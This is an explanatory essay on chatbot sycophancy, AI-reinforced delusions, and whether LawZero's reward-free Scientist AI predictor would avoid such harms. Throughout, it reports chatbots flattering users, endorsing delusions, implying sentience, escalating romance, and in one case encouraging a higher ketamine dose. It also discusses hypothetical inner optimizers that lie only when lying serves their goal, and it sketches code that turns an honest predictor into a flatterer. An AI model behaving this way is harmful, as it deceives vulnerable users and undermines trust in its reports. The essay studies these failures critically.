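People using the ordinary chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random examples, and they gained about as much confidence as people whose AI was told to be sycophantic. People using the enthusiastic version did no worse than those using the ordinary one, which suggests, in line with the simulations, that the choice of examples did more damage than praise did.

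Under the theory, examples that contradicted a guess should have helped much more than examples that confirmed it, but the difference between 14.1% and 8.4% was not statistically significant. The experiment also lasted about five minutes and concerned a rule participants had no stake in. It doesn't show why GPT-5.1 picked unhelpful examples. Approval training may be the reason, but a model that had only learned to continue patterns might also follow 2-4-6 with 8-10-12.

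Warmth and agreement are harder to separate in emotional conversations, though a model could in principle comfort a frightened person without endorsing the conspiracy they fear. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that when open models offered emotional validation to users with delusions, between 73% and 81% of those turns also confirmed the delusion or made harm easier.

### Drift from the assistant character

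Another explanation is that the chatbot stops being the character its developers trained. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) looked for this inside three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, which have 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer the same 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and an oracle, and also as itself. For each character, and for the model as itself, they averaged the activations, the numbers the model's network computes while writing.

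The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

v = (average activation as the assistant) − (average activation across the characters)

Projecting a reply's activations onto v measures how close the model is to its assistant role. Roles such as evaluator and consultant are near the assistant end of v, while ghost and bard are near the other end. When the researchers artificially pushed the models far toward that other end, the models often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style much like that of the transcripts of some delusional spirals.

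Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant's end of the axis when they helped with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, even though the simulated users weren't trying to make them misbehave. Messages that preceded low positions on the axis included emotional confessions and demands that the model describe its inner experience.

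In their example of delusion, a simulated user insisted that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, then moved steadily away from the assistant's end. By the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen was writing "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

The researchers replayed the user's messages while preventing the drift. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position τ on the axis and corrects the activations h whenever they fall below it:

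h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position, assuming v has length 1. If the minimum is 10 and the activations are at 4, the formula adds 6 in the direction of v. If they are at 12, it changes nothing. With the cap in place, Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously, stopped endorsing the delusion and nudged the user toward healthier behavior.

That was one conversation between an invented user and a model that was not at the frontier. In a different experiment, where prompts told the model to play a villain, the same method cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. No one has yet measured how much capping reduces delusion reinforcement across many conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organizations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially while at least one barely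 moved. It measured changes in identity and tone, not agreement with false beliefs, so it shows only that drift is common and that some developers have largely avoided it.

Qwen's replies got worse as it left the assistant role and improved when the researchers held it there. This counts against approval training as the main cause of delusion reinforcement, because the model should then be at its worst when it is most fully in the role it was rewarded for. Mystical characters and devoted confidants come mainly from human writing, which would make imitation the likelier source. The axis also exists in base models. Pushing two of them toward the assistant's end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose.

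But the two explanations are compatible. Lu and colleagues themselves call Qwen's delusional replies sycophantic. Approval training could teach a model to follow the user's lead, even if that means leaving the assistant role when the user wants a mystic. Drift also can't explain everything, because the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered people in ordinary conversations. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one with an approval signal and one without, and run the same conversations on both. If the approval-trained copy drifted further, or endorsed more delusions at the same position on the axis, approval training would be part of the cause.

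### What the chat logs contain

Messages from simulated users reflect only what researchers expect deluded people to say. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead analyzes the chat histories of 19 real users, shared by the users or their families. Many came through the Human Line Project, and Brooks helped recruit participants. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5, though the researchers could not identify the model for nine of the participants.

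The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and defined 28 codes for things that users or chatbots did, such as claiming to be sentient. A Gemini model then applied the codes to every message, looking at the three messages before it for context. On a sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Agreement was much worse for some codes, and the humans often disagreed with each other too, so the frequencies are rough:

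- The chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in most of their messages. The paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another.
- In 37.5% of their messages, they ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.
- In 21.2%, they implied that they were sentient.
- Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs.

The study has no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how unusual this is. Its coding scheme counts summarizing what the user said as sycophancy, and chatbots also do that in harmless conversations. Claims of sentience are more distinctive, and appeared in all but one of the logs. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

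Moore and colleagues also studied which messages preceded longer conversations. For each message, they counted how many more followed in the conversation, adjusting for how far along it already was. After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Chatbots' claims of sentience also predicted longer conversations. The researchers suggest that such tactics may lead to excessive use, even if companies say they don't optimize for time spent.

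This could happen even if romantic messages had no effect on conversation length. Suppose that one conversation in eleven involves an infatuated user and runs for 200 messages, 20% of them romantic. The other ten have 50 messages each, 2% of them romantic, and what people say never affects how long a conversation lasts. On average, a romantic message would still be followed by about 85 more messages and a non-romantic one by only about 43, because most romantic messages come from the long conversation.

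Romantic replies may keep people talking even if the company didn't train the model to write them. A model could learn to write them from novels, where characters declare their love at length. To show training for engagement, researchers would need to know that the company rewarded or selected longer conversations, and that the resulting versions of the model became more romantic. A company could test the narrower claim that romantic replies prolong conversations by suppressing them for a random half of its users and comparing how long the two groups keep chatting.

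### Who keeps the delusion going?

The same logs offer some evidence on who influences whom. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) labeled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then modeled how each endorsement changed the odds of later ones. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and the users in 15.3% of theirs. In the model, an endorsement immediately raises the odds of further endorsements by the same party and by the other, and each effect then fades at its own rate.

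| Direction of influence | Turns until half the push is gone | Average accumulated push (log-odds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User to chatbot | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's own earlier messages had a smaller effect that lasted longer and built up over successive messages. On average, this effect was equivalent to tripling the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users set off sharp increases in delusion and the chatbot then keeps the delusion going.

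A chatbot's endorsements of a user's delusions may come more from staying consistent with itself than from agreeing with the user. This fits what happened when Times reporters gave other chatbots the middle of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, and they continued it much as ChatGPT had. Such consistency requires no approval signal, since a base model learns to continue a text in the way it has been going.

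The study measures prediction over time and can't prove causation, as Mehta and colleagues say. If a conversation stays on AI consciousness for an hour, the chatbot's earlier messages will predict its later ones even if the topic causes both. The labeling method may add to this, because the AI that labeled each message also saw the previous three and may have carried a label forward. But that can hardly explain all of the effect, since the chatbot's influence on itself was still detectable 17 chatbot messages later.

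Their model also fit the data much better when it let the chatbot influence the user than when it let only the user influence the chatbot. This is evidence against the view that chatbots merely echo delusions that would have developed the same way without them. But the evidence comes from 19 people who believed, or whose families believed, that a chatbot had harmed them.

### Prior vulnerability

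Delusions about technology are much older than chatbots. A paper from 1919 describes patients with schizophrenia who believed a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) argue that people with psychosis have always worked books, films and new inventions into their delusions. They also expect chatbots to reinforce such thinking through sycophancy, which a film can't do because it doesn't respond to the viewer.

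The best estimate of how often AI psychosis occurs comes from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, which searched the records of 215,712 patients receiving mental health care and classified 28 of them, about one in 7,700, as having it. In another 28, AI appeared only in the content of psychotic symptoms. These figures are probably too low, because they depend on clinicians asking about chatbots and writing down the answer.

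In 24 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis, the recorded chatbot use came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The count would probably have risen with any popular model, because many more people began using chatbots in the same period and clinicians started hearing about AI psychosis in the news. The timing therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o was unusually harmful, though it may have been.

Individual cases tend to have several causes. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. Drugs had induced the mania, but the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that cases generally have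 multiple causes, with existing vulnerabilities and heavy use interacting with the chatbot's sycophancy and fabrications. Chatbots could also harm people indirectly by keeping them up at night and away from friends, since lost sleep and isolation raise the risk of psychosis.

These proposals are plausible but mostly untested. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on invented patients. Vulnerability is easy to find in hindsight. Torres had no history of mental illness, but he took ketamine, and a clinician who met him after his crisis could treat the drug as a sign of prior risk. But he increased his dose on the chatbot's advice, which complicates that interpretation.

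A user's vulnerability may explain why they spiral when thousands of others don't, but it can't explain why one chatbot encourages a delusional user and another calms them. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot conversations, one reviewer found that GPT-4o reinforced and escalated delusions, with no protective factors. A reviewer of GPT-5 reported that it defused the user's more delusional impulses, though others noticed that it still validated people before correcting them. A chatbot's training can also interact with a user's vulnerability, as when chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up clicks learned to treat easily swayed users differently.

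### If the user gets only a probability

The three explanations have different implications for a system that returns only honest probabilities. If turn-by-turn agreement is the main cause, such a system should help a lot. Its estimate of whether vaccines are dangerous wouldn't depend on which view the user had just voiced, so it wouldn't reinforce an early leaning just because the user had expressed it.

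The user would still choose the questions. Someone in Brooks's position might stop asking whether his theory is true and ask instead whether amateurs have made important discoveries, or whether experts have ever rejected a correct idea. The honest answer to both is a probability near 1. By choosing such questions, he could mislead himself much as the truthful sycophant in the simulations misled people by choosing which truths to tell them.

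The sycophant picks a fact after seeing it, but a user has to pick a question before seeing the answer. Someone who reasons perfectly can't expect to become more confident by choosing questions, because an answer they already expected is weak evidence. Suppose a question would get a "yes" 95% of the time if the theory were true and 94% if it were false. A yes then multiplies the odds on the theory by only 0.95/0.94, or about 1.01. After 12 such answers, a perfect reasoner who started at 50% would be at about 53%. A user who instead multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each yes, as for each fact in the simulation, would be at more than 99%.

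People often ask one-sided questions. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people looking for information about caffeine searched for its risks or its benefits instead of its effects, and didn't notice that their search was one-sided. A predictor could answer every such question correctly and still leave the user deluded. A developer could reduce the danger by showing, next to each answer, how much that answer changes the probability of the theory the user cares about. This would require the system to identify that theory, and the user to look at a number they may be avoiding.

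If drift or self-consistency is the main cause, whether a predictive AI would also reinforce delusions depends on how it handles context. A predictor that answers every question separately can't drift out of character or try to stay consistent with earlier replies. One that receives the whole conversation might still be swayed by it, especially if it was built from an ordinary language model. Developers could easily test this by asking for the probability of the same claim at the start of a conversation and again after 500 enthusiastic messages that contain no new evidence. The two probabilities should be the same.

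If prior vulnerability is the main cause, many of the same people would become ill anyway and might build the predictor into their delusions, as earlier patients did with wires and radios. A system that returns only numbers would at least not tell them that it loves them or that they should take more ketamine. It would probably also hold their attention for much less time than a chatbot does, which could matter if lost sleep and isolation are part of the cause. But a person who is already manic may not want a probability and could open a chatbot instead.

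## Whether a reward-free predictor would avoid these harms

If someone asks a well-calibrated predictor whether their theory is true, the answer should not depend on how much they want it to be true. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how they would build such a predictor and give separate arguments that it would be accurate and that it would be safe. Their main theorem is part of the safety argument, but protection from flattery depends mostly on the accuracy argument.

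### One message, step by step

Suppose a user writes "I have disproved general relativity" and attaches a derivation. LawZero's system would first contextualize the message by recording that the user wrote these words, and when and where. Bengio and colleagues call this record a communication act, and it is true even if the derivation is wrong. The claim that general relativity is wrong for the reason the user gives becomes a separate statement in "factual syntax", the form reserved for properties of the world. Nobody has observed whether this claim is true, so the system must infer its probability.

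The training data go through the same process. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven results enter as facts, and almost everything else enters as a communication act.

This sorting has to be right, because the system treats anything recorded as a fact as true. For instance, ChatGPT wrote programs for Brooks, and a program's output counts as a fact. If a program assumed that his formula worked, the record should state only that the program printed a certain result. If the result were recorded as a measurement of the world, the system would treat his delusion as evidence.

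The Predictor, Q, then estimates the probability of the claim. Its target is the Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the claim, x is the context (including the record of the user's message), Dₙ is the fixed dataset of n records, and P₀ is the prior, which favors simple causal explanations. The training loss is zero only if Q matches Pₙ on every question. The user's confidence can still affect the answer, but only to the extent that it is evidence that the user is right. For disproofs of relativity, it is very weak evidence.

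A component called the Explainer can improve the estimate by proposing relevant statements, such as "the derivation contains an algebra mistake". Q judges how likely each one is and what would follow from it. With invented numbers, Q might give the mistake a probability of 98%, and give the user's claim a probability of 0.05% if there is a mistake and 5% if there isn't. The combined estimate is:

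0.98 × 0.0005 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0015

Whenever a training record contains someone's claim, one of the statements the Explainer proposes must be that the claim is true. Q must therefore assess whether people are right as well as what they tend to write.

Ordinary code, called the Scaffold, controls the release of the 0.15%. It uses the Predictor as a guardrail, obtaining the probability of a designated harm if the user sees the number and if the user sees nothing. If releasing the number raises the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more, the Scaffold returns "noprediction" instead. For example, if the risk of a severe mental-health crisis is 0.9% with the number and 0.3% without it, the log-odds rise by about 1.1, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the release.

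The guardrail compares each answer with silence, which Bengio and colleagues assume is the cautious choice. They say that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis. A delusional spiral is probably one of these cases. If bad news about their theory would upset the user this week, but silence would let the belief grow for a month, a guardrail that considered only the coming week would withhold an answer the user needs.

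### What consequence-invariant training forbids

The ban applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the network, and the rule for choosing between checkpoints. None of these may reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or merely desired. Applied to a product, the rules would look like this:

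| Practice | Permitted? |
| --- | --- |
| Rewarding answers that get thumbs-up clicks | No |
| Choosing the checkpoint that brings most users back | No |
| Choosing the checkpoint whose forecasts prove most accurate after release | No |
| Choosing the checkpoint with the best calibration on the fixed dataset | Yes |
| Training the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers | Yes |
| Withholding an answer because the Predictor expects it to cause harm | Yes, in the Scaffold |
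| Adding the observed effects of old answers to the data for a later training run | Yes |

The reason to forbid choosing the checkpoint that proves most accurate after release is that forecasts can come true because people acted on them. Krueger and colleagues found that selecting for accuracy can favor systems that change their audience.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. Suppose we relabel the possible futures, for example by swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss, without changing the past or any prior probability. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabeled version identically. A process that rewarded Predictors for bringing about heads would fail because it would reward one version more than the other.

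In the paper's example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and the Predictor's published forecasts influence its direction. A Predictor with the required symmetry can't steer the marker toward +5 from both sides, because its mirror image would steer toward −5. It can still steer toward 0, which is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this gap and says that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which it does not analyze. The verbal rule is easier to apply to chatbots. A thumbs-up click is a consequence of an answer, so the rule bars it from affecting training.

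### Do past effects let influence back in?

The last row of the table looks like a loophole, because the Predictor's influence on the world does feed back into its training if the effects of one version's answers become training data for the next.

This gives neither version a direct reason to manipulate anyone. The new version lowers its loss by predicting the recorded effects correctly, and it can't cause events that have already happened. The old version's training is over and never rewarded it for helping a successor.

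Errors can pass from one version of a Predictor to the next more easily than goals can. Suppose the old version gave a theory a 10% chance when the evidence supported only 2%, and 300 customers, encouraged by that answer, wrote posts defending the theory. If the next version treats these 300 communication acts as independent evidence, each multiplying the odds by 1.01, the odds rise about 20-fold and its estimate goes from 2% to 29%. If it could trace all the posts to one mistaken answer, its estimate would stay near 2%. But the metadata described in the paper cover an author's identity, venue and date, not what the author had been reading.

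The mathematical rule doesn't prevent this because it holds the past fixed, and by the second run the past includes the old version's influence. Every run could therefore satisfy the rule while errors accumulate from one run to the next.

Goals could return if people also selected among designs between training runs. A laboratory might maintain several designs, retrain each on new data, and keep the one whose later versions forecast best. A design whose early versions made people more predictable would then have an advantage. Bengio and colleagues require the prior and the data collection to be neutral, which arguably rules this out, but they explicitly ban selection only within a training process. Extending the ban to the choice of designs and data sources between runs would be safer.

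### The safety bound

Even if training never rewards influence, it might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this at any point in training:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The designers choose a harmful event H and an acceptable increase in its log-odds, A_safe. A Predictor is "dangerous", in the technical sense used here, if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with never answering anything. These log-odds are calculated under the posterior Pₙ, so a harm that the data give no reason to expect would not count.

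Possible Predictors can be grouped into bands, each with nearly the same training loss. In each band, some fraction of randomly initialized Predictors would be dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band.

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad times its initial value, which was at most R_shell. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it can't exceed the product either. These invented values show how much depends on the two factors:

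| R_shell | C_bad | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 million | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | None, since the product is 10 |

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either factor in practice. They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires a rare pattern of errors, and that C_bad is small because training has no direct signal toward that pattern. Researchers could refute the claim about R_shell by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

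A random network with a high loss plausibly has no elaborate plan, but the bound also needs dangerous Predictors to be rare among those with low loss. Simple sampling can't check this, because a random network almost never has a low loss. C_bad raises a similar difficulty. If the abilities that make a network a good forecaster tend to come with goals, training will favor networks with goals even though it doesn't reward any consequence. One proposed test for this problem, called accidental correlation, is to check whether anything visible to the training algorithm, such as the size of a Predictor's gradients, helps identify the dangerous ones among Predictors with equal loss.

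The wider safety argument also assumes that the ideal posterior would be safe behind its guardrail over a whole deployment, which is not guaranteed because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. Suppose the threshold is a 0.1 increase in the log-odds of a psychotic episode, and each of 100 answers raises them by 0.05. Every answer passes, but if the increases add up, the odds grow about 148-fold, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes roughly 1.5%. The paper mentions a running risk budget as one possible solution but leaves the details to future work. A guardrail for people like Brooks would need such a budget, since any single reply in a spiral can look harmless.

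### Does the bound cover flattery?

Bengio and colleagues restrict the safety argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. Such harms require many errors, or very large ones, in the guardrail's risk estimates. The argument does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to limited data or computing power. Most of their examples are large-scale, such as an AI that escapes human oversight or concentrates resources under one actor's control.

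One example is much closer to delusional spirals. The Predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at first. The example involves 100 users, each with 100 safety-critical turns. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that would make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This calculation is only an illustration, and the paper's theorem does not assume independence.

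The same arithmetic gives very different results for smaller harms:

| Harm | Separate errors needed | Fraction of Predictors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 users misled over 100 turns each | 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| One user misled over 100 turns | 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| One user given one welcome falsehood, which the guardrail also fails to catch | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any number of users misled by one shared bias | 1 | 1 in 100 |

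The theorem would still hold if the designers defined H as harm to a single vulnerable user. But R_shell might no longer be small, and then the bound would offer little reassurance.

The last row is the most relevant to sycophancy, because a sycophantic system may make one mistake 10,000 times rather than 10,000 separate mistakes. For example, it may overrate whatever the user believes and underrate the danger of encouraging it. The paper's appendix accounts for this by counting only the independent errors that must occur together. It also includes the caveat that the argument for rarity weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss.

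Bengio and colleagues discuss a systematic error of meaning that happens to favor H. They reply that such an error would still have to be rare among Predictors with similar losses, and that consequence-invariant training would not push a Predictor toward it. The second point is persuasive, but the first is much weaker for a simple bias than for a coordinated plot, because a bias needs no planning and could easily arise from the training text.

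### What accuracy has to do

Protection from flattery therefore depends mainly on the argument that Q will come close to the posterior. LawZero claims in *The Case for Scientist AI* that the Predictor "never has any incentive" to tell people what they want to hear, and that a user can't make its guardrail sycophantic just by writing "I believe". Both claims are plausible if training works as intended. A bias toward users' beliefs would raise the training loss wherever the data showed that people were wrong, and no approval signal would offset the increase.

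The formal support is weaker than it sounds because it allows for errors on a small group of unusual questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that overconfident answers become rare with enough training, but the proof assumes that Q converges to the posterior on almost all the questions people ask, not on every one. If one question in 100,000 concerns a user's own revolutionary theory, Q could be wrong about every such theory and still be right 99.999% of the time.

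The caution standard would also miss a fair amount of flattery. At one illustrative setting, Q fails if it gives more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or less than 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Q would therefore pass if it gave 40% to a theory that deserves 2%, even though a hopeful user could keep working on the theory for weeks because of that estimate. Convergence would eventually remove the error, but the caution standard alone wouldn't detect it.

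Even if Q converged perfectly, it would only match the posterior, which can be wrong if the data are poor. This is a minor problem for delusions like Brooks's, because there is plenty of evidence about encryption and levitation, and a posterior based on it would hardly favor his formula. Poor data matter more for beliefs about a user's private life, such as a suspicion that a partner is cheating, where the user may be the system's only source. Contextualization would keep the system from treating the suspicion as a fact, but it can't provide the partner's account.

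### Hidden optimizers

One objection is that training might accidentally create an inner optimizer, a process inside the network that pursues its own goal. This process could keep the training loss low by answering accurately almost all the time, and lie only when lying would advance its goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to reveal its goal in the Explainer's statements or sustain a coordinated pattern of errors. They expect the bound to cover this case because the errors raise the loss and few Predictors have exactly the pattern needed. They also require safety questions to make up a minimum share of training, so that averaging can't hide errors on them.

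That requirement helps, but a few well-placed lies might still reduce accuracy very little. If a million training questions concern safety and an inner optimizer lies on 100 of them, it gets only 0.01% wrong. The reply therefore depends on networks with such optimizers being rare, which the objection disputes.

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues also argued that the system is unlikely to learn a theory with a hidden agenda. The prior penalizes long theories exponentially, so ten extra bits of hidden instructions make a theory 1,024 times less probable. Time spent on secret plans would also leave less computing power for accurate predictions. This is a good reason to doubt that the ideal posterior would favor such a theory, but a weaker reason to trust the network that approximates the posterior, since an inner optimizer would be a flaw in that approximation.

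### Self-fulfilling answers

A predictor can also influence events without having a goal, because people react to its answers. Suppose a user asks whether they will quit their job this year to work on their theory. A low answer would discourage them and make the true probability 10%, while a high answer would encourage them and make it 90%. Either 10% or 90% would be accurate once the user saw it, so accuracy alone is no basis for choosing between them.

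Bengio and colleagues treat the release of an answer as an action whose effects Q can predict. The Scaffold looks for a number q that stays correct after the user has seen it:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

The "do" means the system hypothetically sets the answer to q and predicts what would happen next. If several numbers qualify, the Scaffold chooses by explicit, audited criteria, such as which is less likely to lead to harm. If none does, it can pick the number that comes closest to qualifying. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the answer that makes the fewest commitments about the future. They say that ensuring accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

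The 2025 version of the plan would instead have the predictor answer for a world in which nobody sees its answer. This removes the feedback, but the forecast may be wrong in the real world, where the user does read it. Hudson, in an online discussion of prediction, doubts that training only on cases where predictions have no effect will produce the right behavior in cases where they have one. LawZero's 2026 design partly addresses this by including toy cases in which predictions do have effects, though nobody has shown that what a model learns from them applies to cases involving people.

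When answers are self-fulfilling, a company can also flatter users without lying. If 10% and 90% would each be accurate once released, a Scaffold could always release the one that customers prefer. This is why auditing the Scaffold's criteria matters even when Q is perfectly honest.

### Knowledge the system doesn't express

A network might also represent the truth internally but report something else. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". For example, a flattering predictor might represent both that a derivation is wrong and what the user hopes to hear, then output a compromise between the two.

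Bengio and colleagues rely on the Explainer here. It has to state its reasons in ordinary sentences, Q has to assign a probability to each, and training penalizes probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. If Q gives an algebra mistake a probability of 98% and rates the mistake as fatal to the theory, it can't consistently give the theory 40%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because some of what the network represents may not be expressible in words.

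Fornasiere and colleagues hold the Explainer, the component that generates reasons, to a lower standard of neutrality. They accept that it may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator will evaluate them. This is reasonable for the final number, because if Q's probabilities are coherent, averaging over any statements the Explainer proposes gives the same answer.

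However, the user may also see the Explainer's reasons. The Explainer could list five true points for a theory and none against it, even if Q correctly gave the theory a probability of 0.15%. Chandra and colleagues found that a bot can mislead people with true facts alone. Someone who wants to believe the theory may remember the five points better than the number. LawZero could reduce this risk by having the system also show the statements that lower the probability most.

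### From requirements to a working system

All of this assumes that someone can contextualize an enormous body of text. Bengio and colleagues specify what the process must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They intend it to be automated, so a language model would probably do much of the sorting. Such a model might pass on its own biases, for example by recording a confident claim as a measurement.

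One proposed test is to change only whether a statement appears as a fact or as someone's claim, and check that the answer changes appropriately. Others are to check that answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation, and that the system doesn't accept contradictory statements. Researchers could also fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data, although the full design would start from a random network. If the fine-tuning made the model less sycophantic than the same amount of training on ordinary text, it would be the first direct evidence that contextualization helps.

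LawZero has apparently not published results from any such test. When it announced the formal argument in July 2026, it only proposed experiments to test the assumptions. In September, Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, still wrote about the Scientist AI's "design requirements", and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published on November 10, describes a system that researchers are still building. The claim that contextualization prevents imitation is therefore a reasonable hypothesis without experimental support. It matters a great deal because open models pick up much of their sycophancy from text and sample answers before preference training begins.

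### Turning the predictor back into a flatterer

Even if LawZero's predictor worked perfectly, a company could use it to build a sycophantic chatbot without retraining it.

The company would first need some possible replies, which it could get from an existing chatbot or from the Predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues argue that anyone could in principle recover ordinary next-word prediction from Q, by asking how likely a text beginning with certain words is to continue with a particular one. They mention this to show that their design loses none of a language model's abilities. But a developer could also use it to generate text word by word and bring back the imitated characters that contextualization was meant to keep out.

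For each draft r, the company's code would then ask how likely the user is to click thumbs-up, and send the draft with the highest probability:

best reply = the r that maximizes Q(thumbs-up | conversation, do(send r))

Suppose the Predictor estimates that the user with the disproof of relativity has a 30% chance of clicking thumbs-up for a blunt correction, 55% for a cautious reply, and 90% for a reply that calls him a pioneer. The code sends the reply with the 90% estimate. All three estimates may be honest. The Predictor would also give his theory a 0.15% probability of being correct if queried, but the code doesn't request that estimate.

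This chatbot would have approval as a goal in a stricter sense than the small models that Williams and colleagues trained. It would flatter users who like flattery, be frank with those who like frankness, and change its behavior as soon as the evidence about a user's tastes changed. The Predictor would still have no goal, because the goal would come from the code that picks the reply.

None of this breaks the ban on consequence-dependent training, because nobody trains the Predictor on the clicks. Bengio and colleagues state that a system built around their Predictor may be agentic even if the Predictor is not, and their argument does not cover the safety of such systems. But they require the Scaffold to use explicit, audited criteria, and the acceptable criteria they list concern accuracy and safety, not popularity. An auditor who enforced that list could reject this chatbot. The guardrail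 might also block the most dangerous replies, if the designers had included delusions among the harms and tracked the risk over whole conversations.

Fornasiere and colleagues propose a more direct restriction for public access. Users could ask only factual questions, and could not ask how agents, including people, will behave. This would rule out "Which reply will this person like best?", along with many legitimate questions, such as whether customers will buy a product. But the restriction would not apply to whoever runs the Scaffold. LawZero can't remove the Predictor's ability to predict people's behavior, because the guardrail has to predict how people will react to an answer to judge whether it is harmful.

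Scoring many drafts for every message would be expensive, so a company might also train a cheaper chatbot to imitate the highest-scoring replies. The goal would then no longer be visible in the code, and the cheaper model might learn only a habit of flattering people, much like today's chatbots.

The same code could serve users better if it chose replies by a different criterion, such as how close they would bring the user's beliefs to the Predictor's own estimates. That chatbot would tell the user that his derivation does not refute relativity. It would also choose its words for their effect on him, and it might withhold a true point in his favor if mentioning it would keep his hopes up.
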